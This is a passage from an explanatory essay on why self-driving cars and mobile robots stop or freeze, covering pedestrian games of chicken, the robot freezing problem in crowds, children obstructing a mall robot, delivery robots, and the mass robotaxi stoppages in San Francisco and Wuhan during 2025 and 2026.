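Camara and Fox raise several legal and ethical objections to their own approach. If programmers deliberately include a chance that the car will kill someone, and it does, a court might treat the death as premeditated murder, whereas an accidental death might have been manslaughter. The legal status of milder penalties is unclear, even though the UK Law Commission considered the model in its 2019 review of automated vehicles. Engineers have a professional duty to keep the public safe, and there is almost no precedent for a civilian machine that hurts people on purpose,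 however slightly. The closest comparison they found was the 2014 controversy over Facebook showing some users negative news stories, without their consent, to see whether it made them sad. Fitting the penalty to the person would also raise data protection problems if the car recognised individuals, and equality law problems if it judged them by age or gender.

There are practical objections too. A car that deliberately comes close gives up part of its safety buffer, so it could hit a pedestrian who stumbles. A blind pedestrian may face the extra risk without noticing the warning. The penalty, though mild, would also fall on people who had merely misjudged a gap. It seems least likely to work on someone who wants a confrontation. The man who attacked Fulop's car, for example, probably would not have left because it crept towards him.

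### How people treat cars that yield

In 2026, Soni and Fox ran the first test of the Sequential Chicken model with a real self-driving vehicle. They had 27 volunteers cross 20 times each in front of a small vehicle that chose its speed according to the model and had a safety operator on board. They limited the vehicle to 0.2 metres per second and made the volunteers take small steps, which slowed them to less than a third of normal walking speed. Of 5,773 recorded moments, 572 involved a real conflict over who would go first, and the pedestrian eventually won 57% of these. As the model predicts, people became more likely to give way as they got closer.

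In the best fit to the volunteers' behaviour, avoiding a "collision" was worth only three seconds of their time. Nobody would accept a real collision to save three seconds. The volunteers knew that the vehicle was very slow and that the operator would intervene, so the figure may partly reflect the discomfort of a near miss. Camara and Fox report that in an earlier virtual reality experiment, where the simulated car could hit participants, people would give up almost any amount of time to avoid it. The two settings differed in other ways, but the contrast supports Millard-Ball's main premise that people are bolder when they trust a car to stop.

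The operator had to make three emergency stops. None of the more than 500 other crossings required one. In each case the volunteer said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. Three stops in a laboratory cannot give a rate for city streets, but they show people exploiting a stop because they know it will happen.

The best-known observations on real roads come from Moore, Currano and colleagues' *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (2020). They fitted ordinary cars with fake laser scanners and "Driverless Vehicle" stickers, and hid the driver in a car-seat costume. Interviews confirmed that most pedestrians believed the car was driving itself. In five studies over four years in three countries, the team observed ten cases of what they called griefing, an online gaming term for harassing other players by using the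 game's rules in unintended ways. The behaviour ranged from playful to aggressive.

Moore and colleagues report ten cases in four years, but their summary gives no total number of encounters, so we can't tell how common griefing was. Novelty may also have played a part, since many of these people were presumably seeing a driverless car for the first time. The team could not predict how long the behaviour would take to subside. Something similar was still happening in 2024, when laughing cyclists wove in and out in front of a Waymo carrying a Washington Post reporter in San Francisco.

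Camara and Fox also cite a questionnaire and a study of video recordings as evidence that pedestrians may take advantage of automated vehicles once they understand them. Some clearly do, but most evidently let the cars pass often enough for robotaxis to operate in busy cities, since Waymo tripled its trips in 2025 to 15 million, according to The Star. These pedestrians may doubt that the car has seen them, or they may be polite. Most of the traffic around them still has human drivers, and Waymo's shift towards more assertive driving may have made its cars less certain to give way. Millard-Ball's forecast was about cities where self-driving cars are the norm, so it has not been fully tested yet.

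The men who trapped Green, Fulop and Watson wanted the car to stop, either to get a phone number or to vent their anger. They weren't trying to cross the road, so this differs from a game of chicken, where both sides want to get past. In the earlier example, if someone places a value of 100 instead of 1 on stopping the car, they will stand in front of it as long as the chance of being hit is below 1 in 100, so only a truly dangerous car would deter them.

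Waymo calls these incidents "exceedingly rare", and it may be right. But even if they happened on only one ride in a million, 15 million rides a year would produce 15 of them. Waymo could make some of them shorter or less frightening without threatening anyone, for example by giving riders a horn or getting the car moving as soon as the way is clear. Green's car did not start moving promptly when the men walked away.

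## Mobile robots that freeze in crowds or are blocked by children

A crowd can stop a robot just by walking past, without anyone intending it, unlike the men who deliberately trapped robotaxi passengers in San Francisco. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, named this the "freezing robot" problem. Once a robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless evasive movements. Most of these stops are unnecessary, because there is usually a usable path.

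Trautman and Krause argued that a robot's freezing in crowds has little to do with how well it predicts people's movements, although poor prediction is the natural explanation to assume.

### How uncertainty fills the floor

A robot crossing a busy room has to guess where each person will be over the next few seconds. A common method is to measure a person's position and velocity and assume that they will carry on in the same direction at the same speed. Small errors in the velocity then become large errors in the position. If the position is uncertain by *a* metres and the velocity by *b* metres per second, the uncertainty after *t* seconds is

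√(*a*² + *b*² × *t*²),

before allowing for any change of mind by the pedestrian. With invented values of 0.1 metres for *a* and 0.3 metres per second for *b*, the uncertainty is about 0.3 metres after one second and 1.5 metres after five. A new measurement would shrink it again, but the robot has no measurements of the future.

Suppose two people are walking towards the robot, three metres apart. The robot could easily pass between them. But a planner that keeps clear of everywhere they might plausibly be will, by the fifth second, block off at least 1.5 metres on each side of each person, which closes the gap. With a dozen people, the blocked-off areas overlap and cover the floor. Trautman (2013) calls this an "uncertainty explosion" in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*.

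Many engineers tried to limit the uncertainty. Some built more detailed models of how people walk. Others had the planner hold the uncertainty at a low fixed value, reasoning that the robot would get new measurements and replan long before the five seconds were up. Both approaches work when the crowd is sparse.

### Why perfect predictions do not cure it

To show that they fail in a dense crowd, Trautman gives the planner a forecast with no errors at all. The planner scores each path it could take by adding up the path's length and penalties for colliding with anyone. It knows exactly where all *n* people will walk, so there is nothing left to average over, and the cost is simply

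*c*(robot's path, path of person 1, …, path of person *n*).

The planner picks the path with the lowest penalty. Because the room stays the same size, each extra person takes up some of the remaining floor and makes the best available path worse. Trautman concludes that the lowest penalty rises without limit as the number of people, *n*, grows. Putting the uncertainty back raises it further, because the planner must then avoid places where people might be as well as places where they will be.

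A few people walking shoulder to shoulder down a corridor are enough to cause the effect. A robot that predicts their paths perfectly finds no gap between them and takes a long detour or stops, even if they would have let it through.

The forecast is "perfect" only for paths that stay the same whatever the robot does, whereas people adjust to whoever is coming towards them. The flaw is that the planner's model of the crowd leaves out the robot, and more data on pedestrians would not correct that. The proof also doesn't establish how crowded a real room has to be before a robot freezes. Finding that out takes an experiment.

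### Predicting the robot and the people together

One way to account for the robot's effect on the crowd is to assume that everyone will get out of its way. Trautman rejects this because it would produce an obnoxious and possibly dangerous robot, like a driver who never swerves in a game of chicken. He and Krause instead propose treating the robot as one more member of the crowd, with no priority over the others, and predicting everyone's movements jointly.

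The method begins with a separate forecast for each person and for the robot, giving a probability to every path they might take. It multiplies these together, then multiplies by a further factor for each pair at each moment:

1 − *α* × exp(−*d*² / 2*h*²)

Here *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets how much room they like to keep, and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they avoid each other. With *α* at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the two are in the same spot, about 0.4 if they are *h* apart, and about 0.99 if they are 3*h* apart. This makes combinations of paths in which people bump into each other very improbable. A combination in which two pedestrians each shift slightly and the robot passes between them remains quite likely, because nobody has to do anything unusual.

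The robot finds the most probable combination of paths, takes the first step of its own path, then measures again and repeats the calculation. If somebody doesn't make room, perhaps because they haven't seen the robot or don't want to move, the new measurements gradually outweigh the assumption that they will cooperate, and the robot goes around them.

### Lunchtime at Caltech

Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology (*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*). Their robot had to travel six metres through the lunchtime crowd, between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. Typically between five and thirty people were there. They had no instructions on how to behave, although signs at the door warned of a robot and filming. People in a crowd barely noticed the first version of the robot, so the team built it up to roughly the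 size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat and a tablet for a face.

Overhead cameras tracked the crowd, but the team gave the planner data on only the five people most likely to collide with the robot, to imitate what a robot could see for itself. Over about three months, the team collected 488 runs from around 800 attempts. An operator walked nearby and hit an emergency stop if the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was acting to avoid a collision. The team counted such a run as unsafe.

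A planner that predicted each person's movement separately was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs. The basic joint planner, which predicted that people would make room for the robot, was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs. Adding an estimate of which food counter each person was heading for reduced this to 19% of 108 runs. Estimating destinations helped much less than predicting that people would make room, as Trautman and Krause's argument would suggest.

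The separate planner planned as if nobody could see the robot. It found no way through the middle and crept along the walls, where the robot could not steer precisely enough to avoid hitting things. It rarely failed by standing still. A fourth planner came much closer to stopping by default. It drove straight ahead, slowed when a collision looked likely and stopped if no speed was safe. It was always safe, by design, but above about 0.55 people per square metre it stopped moving forward and waited for people to leave. At that density the separate planner was still moving, and was unsafe more than 80% of the time.

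The best joint planner did well on both counts until the crowd became dense. At most crowd densities, it took about as long as a human driving the robot by remote control. In the two densest groups of runs, however, all five of its attempts were unsafe, while the human operators never needed an emergency stop. Trautman and colleagues therefore overstate its safety when they summarise its performance as comparable with that of human operators near one person per square metre, which is a shoulder-to-shoulder crowd. They acknowledge that all their planners consistently failed above 0.8 people per square metre. They also suspect that having an operator so close to the robot affected how the crowd behaved.

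One customer found a weakness that the safety figures do not capture. When a collision was imminent, the robot stopped moving forward and turned on the spot to look for a way out. The customer noticed this and moved around with it to stay in front, which the team called the "robot dance". The joint planner can go around someone who stands still and refuses to yield, but this customer kept the robot in place by following its turns.

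People may also fail to cooperate without meaning to obstruct the robot. In a later user study, 80 people shared a cramped workspace with robots, two people at a time. They often did not return the robot's cooperation, and it performed worse as a result. The study also found that the usual measure of prediction accuracy, the average distance between predicted and actual positions, did not reliably indicate how well a robot would navigate. These findings support Trautman and Krause's diagnosis but weaken the case for their remedy, at least where there is little room to step aside.

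### Steering away before the gap closes

*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) steers the robot around areas where it might freeze, rather than relying on people to make room. The robot tracks pedestrians with a depth camera and identifies those whose direction and speed will bring them closer to it. It predicts where they will be a moment later and draws the smallest convex outline containing all those positions, which marks the zone where it might freeze. If the robot is about to enter this zone, it turns by the smallest angle that avoids it, or passes behind the nearest person. In crowds denser than one person per square metre, it switches to a policy trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

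The team counted a robot as frozen if it was stuck or oscillating for more than ten seconds. In one simulation, a pedestrian walked straight at the robot and halted in front of it. Robots using three earlier methods froze in every trial when the pedestrian started three metres away, and in 81% to 100% of trials when the pedestrian started four metres away. Robots using Frozone did not freeze at either distance.

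These numbers come from simulations with a single pedestrian, who stayed put after halting, unlike the customer in the cafeteria. The team used one pedestrian because that makes freezing easier to measure. The tests with several people measured how often the robot arrived without a collision. In a corridor with 15 pedestrians, Frozone succeeded 60% of the time and the best earlier method 40%. With five people moving at random, Frozone again succeeded 60% of the time, slightly less often than one of its rivals. So a robot that avoids freezing in front of one person may still fail to get through a group. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues say they cannot eliminate freezing without human cooperation.

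A crowd can also stop a robot by hiding the walls and corners it uses to locate itself. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, point out that freezing and getting lost each make the other harder to escape, because a lost robot has to move somewhere with recognisable features, which it can't do while frozen, and a frozen robot can't plan a route out while lost. Their robot keeps a list of distinctive places on its map. When it gets lost, it heads for one that has plenty of landmarks, looks reachable through the crowd and lies roughly on its way.

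### Children in a shopping mall

All these methods assume that people are trying to get somewhere. Researchers who ran a social robot in a Japanese shopping mall found that many children were more interested in the robot than in getting anywhere. It stopped when they stood in its way, and they kept standing there. Some insulted it, and a few kicked or punched it.

A robot has few good responses to this. It can't push past a child, and other research has found that it is difficult to talk children out of it. The mall researchers decided that the robot should leave before the abuse started. They used their observations to build a statistical model of how likely abuse was, given who was near the robot. They combined it with a simulator of how pedestrians move, so that the robot could estimate how the risk would change and escape in time. It escaped by moving closer to adults, presumably because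 children behave better when an adult is watching.

In a test in the real mall, children abused the robot less when it used the model. This is useful because the method required neither cooperation from the children nor threats to them. The result also suggests that who is standing nearby can matter as much as what the robot does.

A robot that leaves gets kicked less, but it also abandons whatever it was doing there. This hardly matters if its job is to greet shoppers, who can be found anywhere in the mall, but a robot guarding a particular doorway would have failed. Because its model is based on probabilities, the robot will also leave some children who would have been friendly, which is equivalent to an unneeded stop. Children can no longer pin the robot down, but they still decide where it can work.

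To escape, the robot also needs somewhere to go and an adult to go to. Another group of researchers gave this as a reason to look for ways to get bystanders to step in. In the shopping mall, the robot could then stay where it was, but it would have to ask a stranger to deal with somebody else's child.

### Delivery robots on the pavement

Sidewalk delivery robots, small wheeled vehicles that carry food and parcels, have brought these problems to the narrow city sidewalks they share with pedestrians. McClure (2026), in *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*, complains that the robots too often do not understand the rules of the road or the sidewalk.

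On 31 August 2026, a woman out for a run in Chicago filmed several robots from the delivery company Coco clustered together on the sidewalk. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports the company's explanation that an error had made the robots reroute at the same moment as they left their station for the day. Nobody had obstructed the robots, and no pedestrian had confused them. Each robot may have been responding sensibly to the others around it, even though together they blocked the sidewalk.

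A runner can go around a cluster of robots by stepping into the road. Somebody in a wheelchair may not be able to, if the kerb is high or the nearest ramp is behind the robots. This changes how readily a delivery robot should stop. Under the stopping rule set out earlier, a machine should stop when the chance of danger is above *D* / (*D* + *H*), where *D* is the harm done by an unneeded stop and *H* is the harm done by a missed one. Both values are different for a robot than for a car. A small, slow robot does much less harm than a car when it hits someone, though it could still knock over a frail person. Suppose *H* is 10,000 units instead of the million used for the car. If an unneeded stop does 100 units of harm, the robot should stop when the chance of danger is above about 1 in 100. If the stop traps a wheelchair user and does 1,000 units of harm, the threshold is 1 in 11.

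A safe stop for a delivery robot should include first getting out of the wheelchair user's way, without driving at them. Where there is room, a machine this small can reverse or pull in beside a wall, which a car in a traffic lane often can't do. Wider and smoother pavements would also help. According to Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026), cities are exploring whether revenue and data from the robots could pay for improvements that make sidewalks more accessible. This would benefit wheelchair users only if the extra space did not fill up with more robots.

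People have also started to block delivery robots deliberately. Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired University of Pennsylvania professor, spent months standing in front of Uber Eats robots in Philadelphia. Sottile (2026), in *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*, writes that she did this habitually when she met one. Police arrested her for disorderly conduct on 14 October 2026. She told PhillyVoice, in *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (2026), that she was protesting human couriers' loss of work, that the First Amendment protected her right to do so, and that she would do it again.

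Marvin's method was even cheaper than the San Francisco activists' traffic cones, since she only had to stand still. A better planner would not resolve her objection or theirs. She was arrested, whereas in the Denver case prosecutors doubted that there was a crime without damage. A disorderly conduct charge avoids that difficulty because it concerns a person's behaviour in public, but police must distinguish obstructing a robot from standing on a public sidewalk, which everyone is normally free to do.

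## Fleets that stopped all at once in San Francisco and Wuhan

Cones, angry pedestrians and curious children stop machines one or a few at a time. In 2025 and 2026, a power cut in San Francisco, a computer fault in Wuhan and the crowd at a San Francisco fireworks show each stopped dozens of robotaxis or more within hours. None was an attack. A company's cars run the same software and rely on the same support staff, so an event that stops one car can stop many, all needing help at once.

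### The power cut of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark, and the city advised residents to stay at home. The company's fullest account is Waymo (2026), its answers to questions from the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point.

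Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and then take turns crossing. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from remote assistance that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the days after the power cut, says the company introduced this check out of caution when it first deployed the cars. The check had worked well in smaller outages.

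According to the filing, the first signals failed around noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. Around 5 p.m. the cars began sending far more confirmation requests than usual. Staff took longer to answer, and some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking the cars or calling them back. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

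In videos that Fortune described, some cars halted abruptly with their hazard lights flashing and did not cross the intersection. Others stopped in the middle of it, and drivers had to swerve around them.

According to city records, the trouble started earlier than Waymo says. The first firefighters to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo blocking traffic, and emergency dispatchers began phoning the company at around 3 p.m. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, said that problems with the cars began "almost immediately", The Voice of San Francisco reported. Waymo's explanation covers only the backlog of requests, so both accounts could be right if a few cars had already got stuck for other reasons.

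### How a check meant for rare doubt became a queue

A blackout gives all the cars the same question at once. An imaginary fleet with invented numbers shows how sharply this changes the wait.

Suppose 1,000 cars share ten helpers, and each helper takes 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 20 requests a minute. If each car asks for help once every two hours, the fleet sends about eight requests a minute, so the helpers are idle more than half the time and almost no car waits.

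Then the power fails, and each car has to ask after every ten minutes of driving. If all 1,000 cars were moving, they would send 100 requests a minute, five times as many as the helpers can clear, so a queue forms. A car in the queue sends no new requests, which slows the queue's growth. The queue stops growing when the cars still on the move send only 20 requests a minute. That happens when about 200 cars are driving, because 200 / 10 = 20. The other 800 are waiting, and since the helpers release 20 a minute, each car waits about

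800 / 20 = 40 minutes.

Each answer takes 30 seconds to give. When the cars send requests 12 times as often as before, the wait for an answer rises from almost nothing to 40 minutes.

Hiring more helpers is expensive. With 20 helpers, about 400 cars would be driving at any moment and 600 would be waiting, each for 15 minutes. Keeping the whole fleet moving would take about 50 helpers, but only about four would be busy on an ordinary day. Reducing how often the cars request help costs much less, if it is safe.

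The queue also changes the threshold in the earlier stopping rule, which was about 1 in 10,000 when an unneeded stop was a loss of 100 units and a missed one a loss of 1,000,000. Suppose that the 100 units represent a 30-second wait and that the loss grows in proportion to time. A 40-minute wait is then a loss of 8,000 units, and the threshold rises to 8,000 / 1,008,000, or about 1 in 126. It rises because the other cars in the queue make the wait 80 times as long, while the intersection is as dangerous as before. A car's own sensors cannot detect the queue, but the company knows how long it is and could tell each car, which might then pull in to the kerb before asking for help, if there was room.

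### Counting stops and counting cars

California's regulators define a stoppage event as a stop of two minutes or more in which a robotaxi cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo's cars logged 1,593 of them in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. In more than 96% of these events, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the other cars, some of which were parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo cautions that the total may include stops in traffic jams or behind other stationary vehicles, so it does not measure the trouble at dark signals. Only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car had needed help.

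Several accounts have reported the number of these events as the number of vehicles. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Only 829 were in the area. The events average about 1.9 per car, though some cars may have had several and others none. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that some cars had stopped more than once.

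Waymo prefers to cite the more than 7,000 dark signals its cars crossed that day. Even if every stoppage event had happened at a dark signal, that would be only about 23 events per 100 crossings, so most crossings involved no long wait. But a car that stood at an intersection for half an hour and then crossed counts as a success twice, as a dark signal crossed and as a stoppage event that needed no retrieval. Neither figure measures how long the cars stood there. The 1,593 stoppage events lasted at least two minutes each, which adds up to at least 53 hours, and the true total could be several times that. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, company representatives declined to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

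The company also withheld the number of stops at first. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that its lawyer told the state commission in early January that the number was a trade secret. Three weeks later Waymo released it voluntarily, but still claimed confidentiality for its regular reports.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's transport, fire, police and emergency departments, lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, against six on the Saturday before. The agency merged repeated calls about the same incident and left out complaints that gave no location. A quarter of the incidents involved more than one car. The agency considers the count too low because its staff were busy with the emergency and had little time to write reports.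 It also concedes that the effects of the stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut, which would have jammed the streets anyway.

Most of these reports came in between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo suspended its service. The suspension stopped new rides but did not move the cars already stuck, and Waymo let trips in progress continue so riders could reach their destinations.

The city and Waymo also disagree about how often emergency crews had to move the cars. Waymo knows of two instances, while the city documented at least four and believes there were many more. Neither explains the difference in its filing. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved another 62 cars. SFCTA counted at least 63 manual retrievals in total, which is close enough to Waymo's figures to suggest that the dispute is mainly about who moved the cars.

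### Delays to emergency crews

The power cut was already straining the emergency services. Dispatchers took about 40% more 911 calls than on an average day, and calls to the fire department rose 58%. The large majority of the 911 calls were unrelated to robotaxis.

Dispatchers also had to call Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times between roughly 3 and 8 p.m. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, and SFMTA says most of this was probably time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

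Fire department records identify three incidents in which the cars got in the way:

- At the substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo to let further crews through, in place of their normal duties.
- A disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance on its way to a call. Staff phoned the hotline 14 minutes after the ambulance had set out, and again 27 minutes later to ask when a Waymo crew would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
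- At another fire, the first unit arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo blocked a second one. The city had twice sent driverless car companies a message to avoid the area. A dispatcher who called to have the car removed was still on hold ten minutes later.

Stationary Waymos also blocked public transport vehicles in seven of the 42 incidents, one of them for 41 minutes. The filing does not record whether the ambulance's delay harmed the patient waiting for it.

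The hotline probably failed for the same reason as the confirmation checks. According to SFCTA, Waymo blamed its slow answers to emergency crews on the surge in requests from its cars. The company's remote assistance staff include the team that coordinates with those crews, so a blackout can overload both jobs at once. But the city had struggled to reach Waymo before. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, its dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. On 20 December Mayor Daniel Lurie again contacted the company's executives and got through almost at once, though his access to them does little to help ambulance crews.

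One stopped car can do similar harm without a blackout. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance responding to the mass shooting in Austin, Texas, mentioned earlier. KQED does not report how long the delay lasted. The case still shows why the average harm per stop can mislead a designer. The same stop might delay a commuter by a minute or do much greater harm to a wounded person, and the car usually cannot detect who is behind it.

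### Waymo's fix and the March hearing

Waymo has made two changes to reduce the queue. Its staff now get an alert when requests about dark traffic signals rise suddenly, so that they can respond sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out and alert its cars. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, said that cars with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

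In the imaginary fleet, this would be like going back from a request every ten minutes to one every two hours. It may also improve the cars' judgement. When a car sees an unlit signal, the signal may have lost power, or the car's cameras may have missed the light. If the company knows that the whole neighbourhood has no power, a power cut becomes far more likely and the car has less reason for doubt. It can then make fewer unnecessary stops without accepting more danger.

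The fix removes a human check at intersections where other drivers are improvising, and Waymo has given no crash figures for dark signals that would show how much that check improved safety. The fix also depends on someone noticing the outage and alerting the cars when the company's own buildings may have lost power. It covers only dark signals, not other disruptions such as floods or parades.

Waymo defended its response on 2 March 2026 before a committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, said the company took "full responsibility" for the gaps in communication. Supervisors pressed Waymo's representatives on staffing. KQED reports that Waymo employs 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars, but Waymo says 70 is the number on duty at once, so the full staff must be larger. The figure covers every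 city where Waymo operates, so it does not show how many people were available to answer San Francisco's cars in December.

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the assistants work in the Philippines. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how the company could justify relying on them in a local emergency, and Jain replied that their location "had no implications" for the outage. The published delays support Jain. A signal between a car and an assistance centre typically takes 150 milliseconds each way if the centre is in the US and 250 milliseconds if it is abroad. The difference is a tenth of a second, while cars waited in the queue for minutes. Mahmood's concern about the number of assistants was better founded. Jain said that Waymo analyses demand and can add assistants to match, but on 20 December it did not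 add them quickly enough. Cooper said that staffing for major incidents had since improved, but could not say by how many people.

Cooper also would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into the cars' software, as the fire and emergency departments had recommended. Both sides agreed that firefighters should not have to clear robotaxis from the road. Mahmood contrasted the city's long wait on hold with a new state law that would soon require companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds. Supervisor Myrna Melgar said afterwards that Waymo's support arrangements were adequate "for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster. The queue example supports her distinction, because a staff that is half idle on a normal day can be far too small in a blackout.

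### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Four weeks after the hearing, a robotaxi fleet in Wuhan stopped without any outside event to trigger it. The fleet belonged to Apollo Go, which is run by the Chinese search and AI company Baidu, and Wuhan was one of the service's main cities. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that the cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The police blamed a system failure and reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

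One rider, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated ring road when the car stopped abruptly. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that a trip that normally takes about 20 minutes took Lu nearly two hours. Customer service did not answer, and Lu waited half an hour before a recorded message gave the cause as a "network issue". The doors would open, but Lu stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The car moved off the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded.

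Other riders had different experiences with the same system. One reached an agent within seconds, was told that staff were on their way, and got out. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that another pressed the emergency button several times, but the system hung up, and the rider phoned customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. An overloaded support desk would produce such mixed results, as it did in San Francisco, but Baidu has not confirmed that its support desk was overloaded.

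Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought it more likely that the cars had lost contact with the company's central system than that their driving software had failed. The "network issue" message fits this, and 凤凰网 also describes a fault in the cloud, the remote computers that support the cars. Robotaxis do their own driving, so a lost connection does not by itself explain why they stopped. Presumably someone had decided that a car should halt when it loses contact. An unnamed industry source similarly suggested that a safety self-check had stopped the cars by design.

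If so, the rule makes sense for one car, because without a connection it cannot get advice and nobody can see whether its passengers are in trouble. But when 100 cars lose contact in the same minute, the rule blocks roads across a city. Zhu said the cars should ideally have pulled over, which would have reduced the danger to riders and other drivers even if the fault remained.

*趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026), a commentary on the stoppage, describes a draft national standard from June 2026. The standard would require a car that loses its connection or its remote help to reach a safe stop using its own systems, for instance by slowing down and pulling over. Since the Wuhan cars did stop, the rule would prevent a repeat only if it also governed where a car stops, which critics found that the term "minimal risk condition" leaves open.

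San Francisco's cars were carrying riders again the next day, but Apollo Go stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan on 1 April and did not return for about four months. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reported that China paused new permits for such cars nationwide. In early August the service reopened in three Wuhan districts. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) found that riders in one of them could place an order but waited a long time for a car to accept it. By early September Baidu had not published the specific cause of the fault or the details of its remedy. The stoppage lasted hours, so almost all the lost availability came from the suspension that followed.

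### Fireworks and flat batteries

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for a fireworks show, according to *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026). When they tried to go home, Waymo's cars blocked intersections, and some people were stuck behind them for over three hours. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that dozens of the cars stalled in the gridlock. Several ran out of charge, and crews towed them. More than 30 got stuck in the show's only parking area and blocked it for hours, according to KQED (2026).

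Waymo said the batteries died while the cars were stuck in heavy traffic, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026). On that account, the jam came first and the dead cars made it worse. Each one took up road space, so the cars behind it would have waited longer and used more of their own charge. A human driver with a low battery might have left early or pulled into a side street before getting stuck, and Waymo could have had its cars do the same.

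The robotaxis were only one cause of the delays that evening. KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4* also mentions fog, crowds on foot and queues for buses, and reports that residents questioned how the city had planned for the crowd. No published figures separate the delay the robotaxis caused from the delay that 100,000 people leaving at once would have caused anyway.

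The power-cut fix could hardly have helped in July, when cars were short of charge and room to move, because telling cars about dark signals reduces only one kind of request. In both events, Waymo had many cars in a place where conditions were getting worse for all of them.

### Causes that a whole fleet shares

Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) called Wuhan the second mass robotaxi failure in under four months and blamed the cars' dependence on central cloud systems. That explanation fits Wuhan much better than San Francisco. In San Francisco, according to Waymo, the cars could still reach the company, but there were too few people to answer them. In July, the cars ran short of battery charge instead. A company with a perfectly reliable network could still have its fleet stop in a blackout or a crowd.

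Availability figures do not capture this risk. Suppose each of 1,000 cars is out of action 1% of the time. If the causes are unrelated, about ten cars are stopped at any moment and hardly ever more than 25, so a few recovery crews can cope. If every stop has the same cause, all 1,000 cars are stopped together 1% of the time and none are stopped the rest of the time. Availability is 99% in both cases, but only the second jams the city's traffic and leaves nearly every car waiting for the same few crews.

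A blackout also confuses human drivers all at once, and some handle dark signals badly. But they don't have to queue for permission to cross, and they don't all follow one company's rule about when to give up. A fleet's uniformity is usually an advantage because an engineer who corrects a mistake in one car corrects it in all of them, but it also spreads a bad default to every car.

San Francisco's agencies were therefore more concerned about larger fleets or larger emergencies than about assigning exact blame for what happened in December. In their filing, they point to the fires that followed the 1906 earthquake and argue that companies should plan how to get their cars off evacuation routes quickly. An earthquake could cut power, block roads and disrupt communications at the same time. The cars would then often need help interpreting their surroundings while the staff who provide it were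 hard to reach, and a larger fleet would leave more cars standing in the street.

A company can avoid a mass stoppage by taking its cars off the road beforehand, which keeps them from blocking ambulances but leaves riders without the service. Waymo was doing this by November 2026. On 18 November it paused its San Francisco service after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell (2026) in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. Five days later, it suspended all service in the city before more storms arrived. Barmann (2026) writes in *Monday Morning Headlines* that this pause had no end date and that Mayor Lurie welcomed it.

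## A study of driving software that stops for harmless roadside objects

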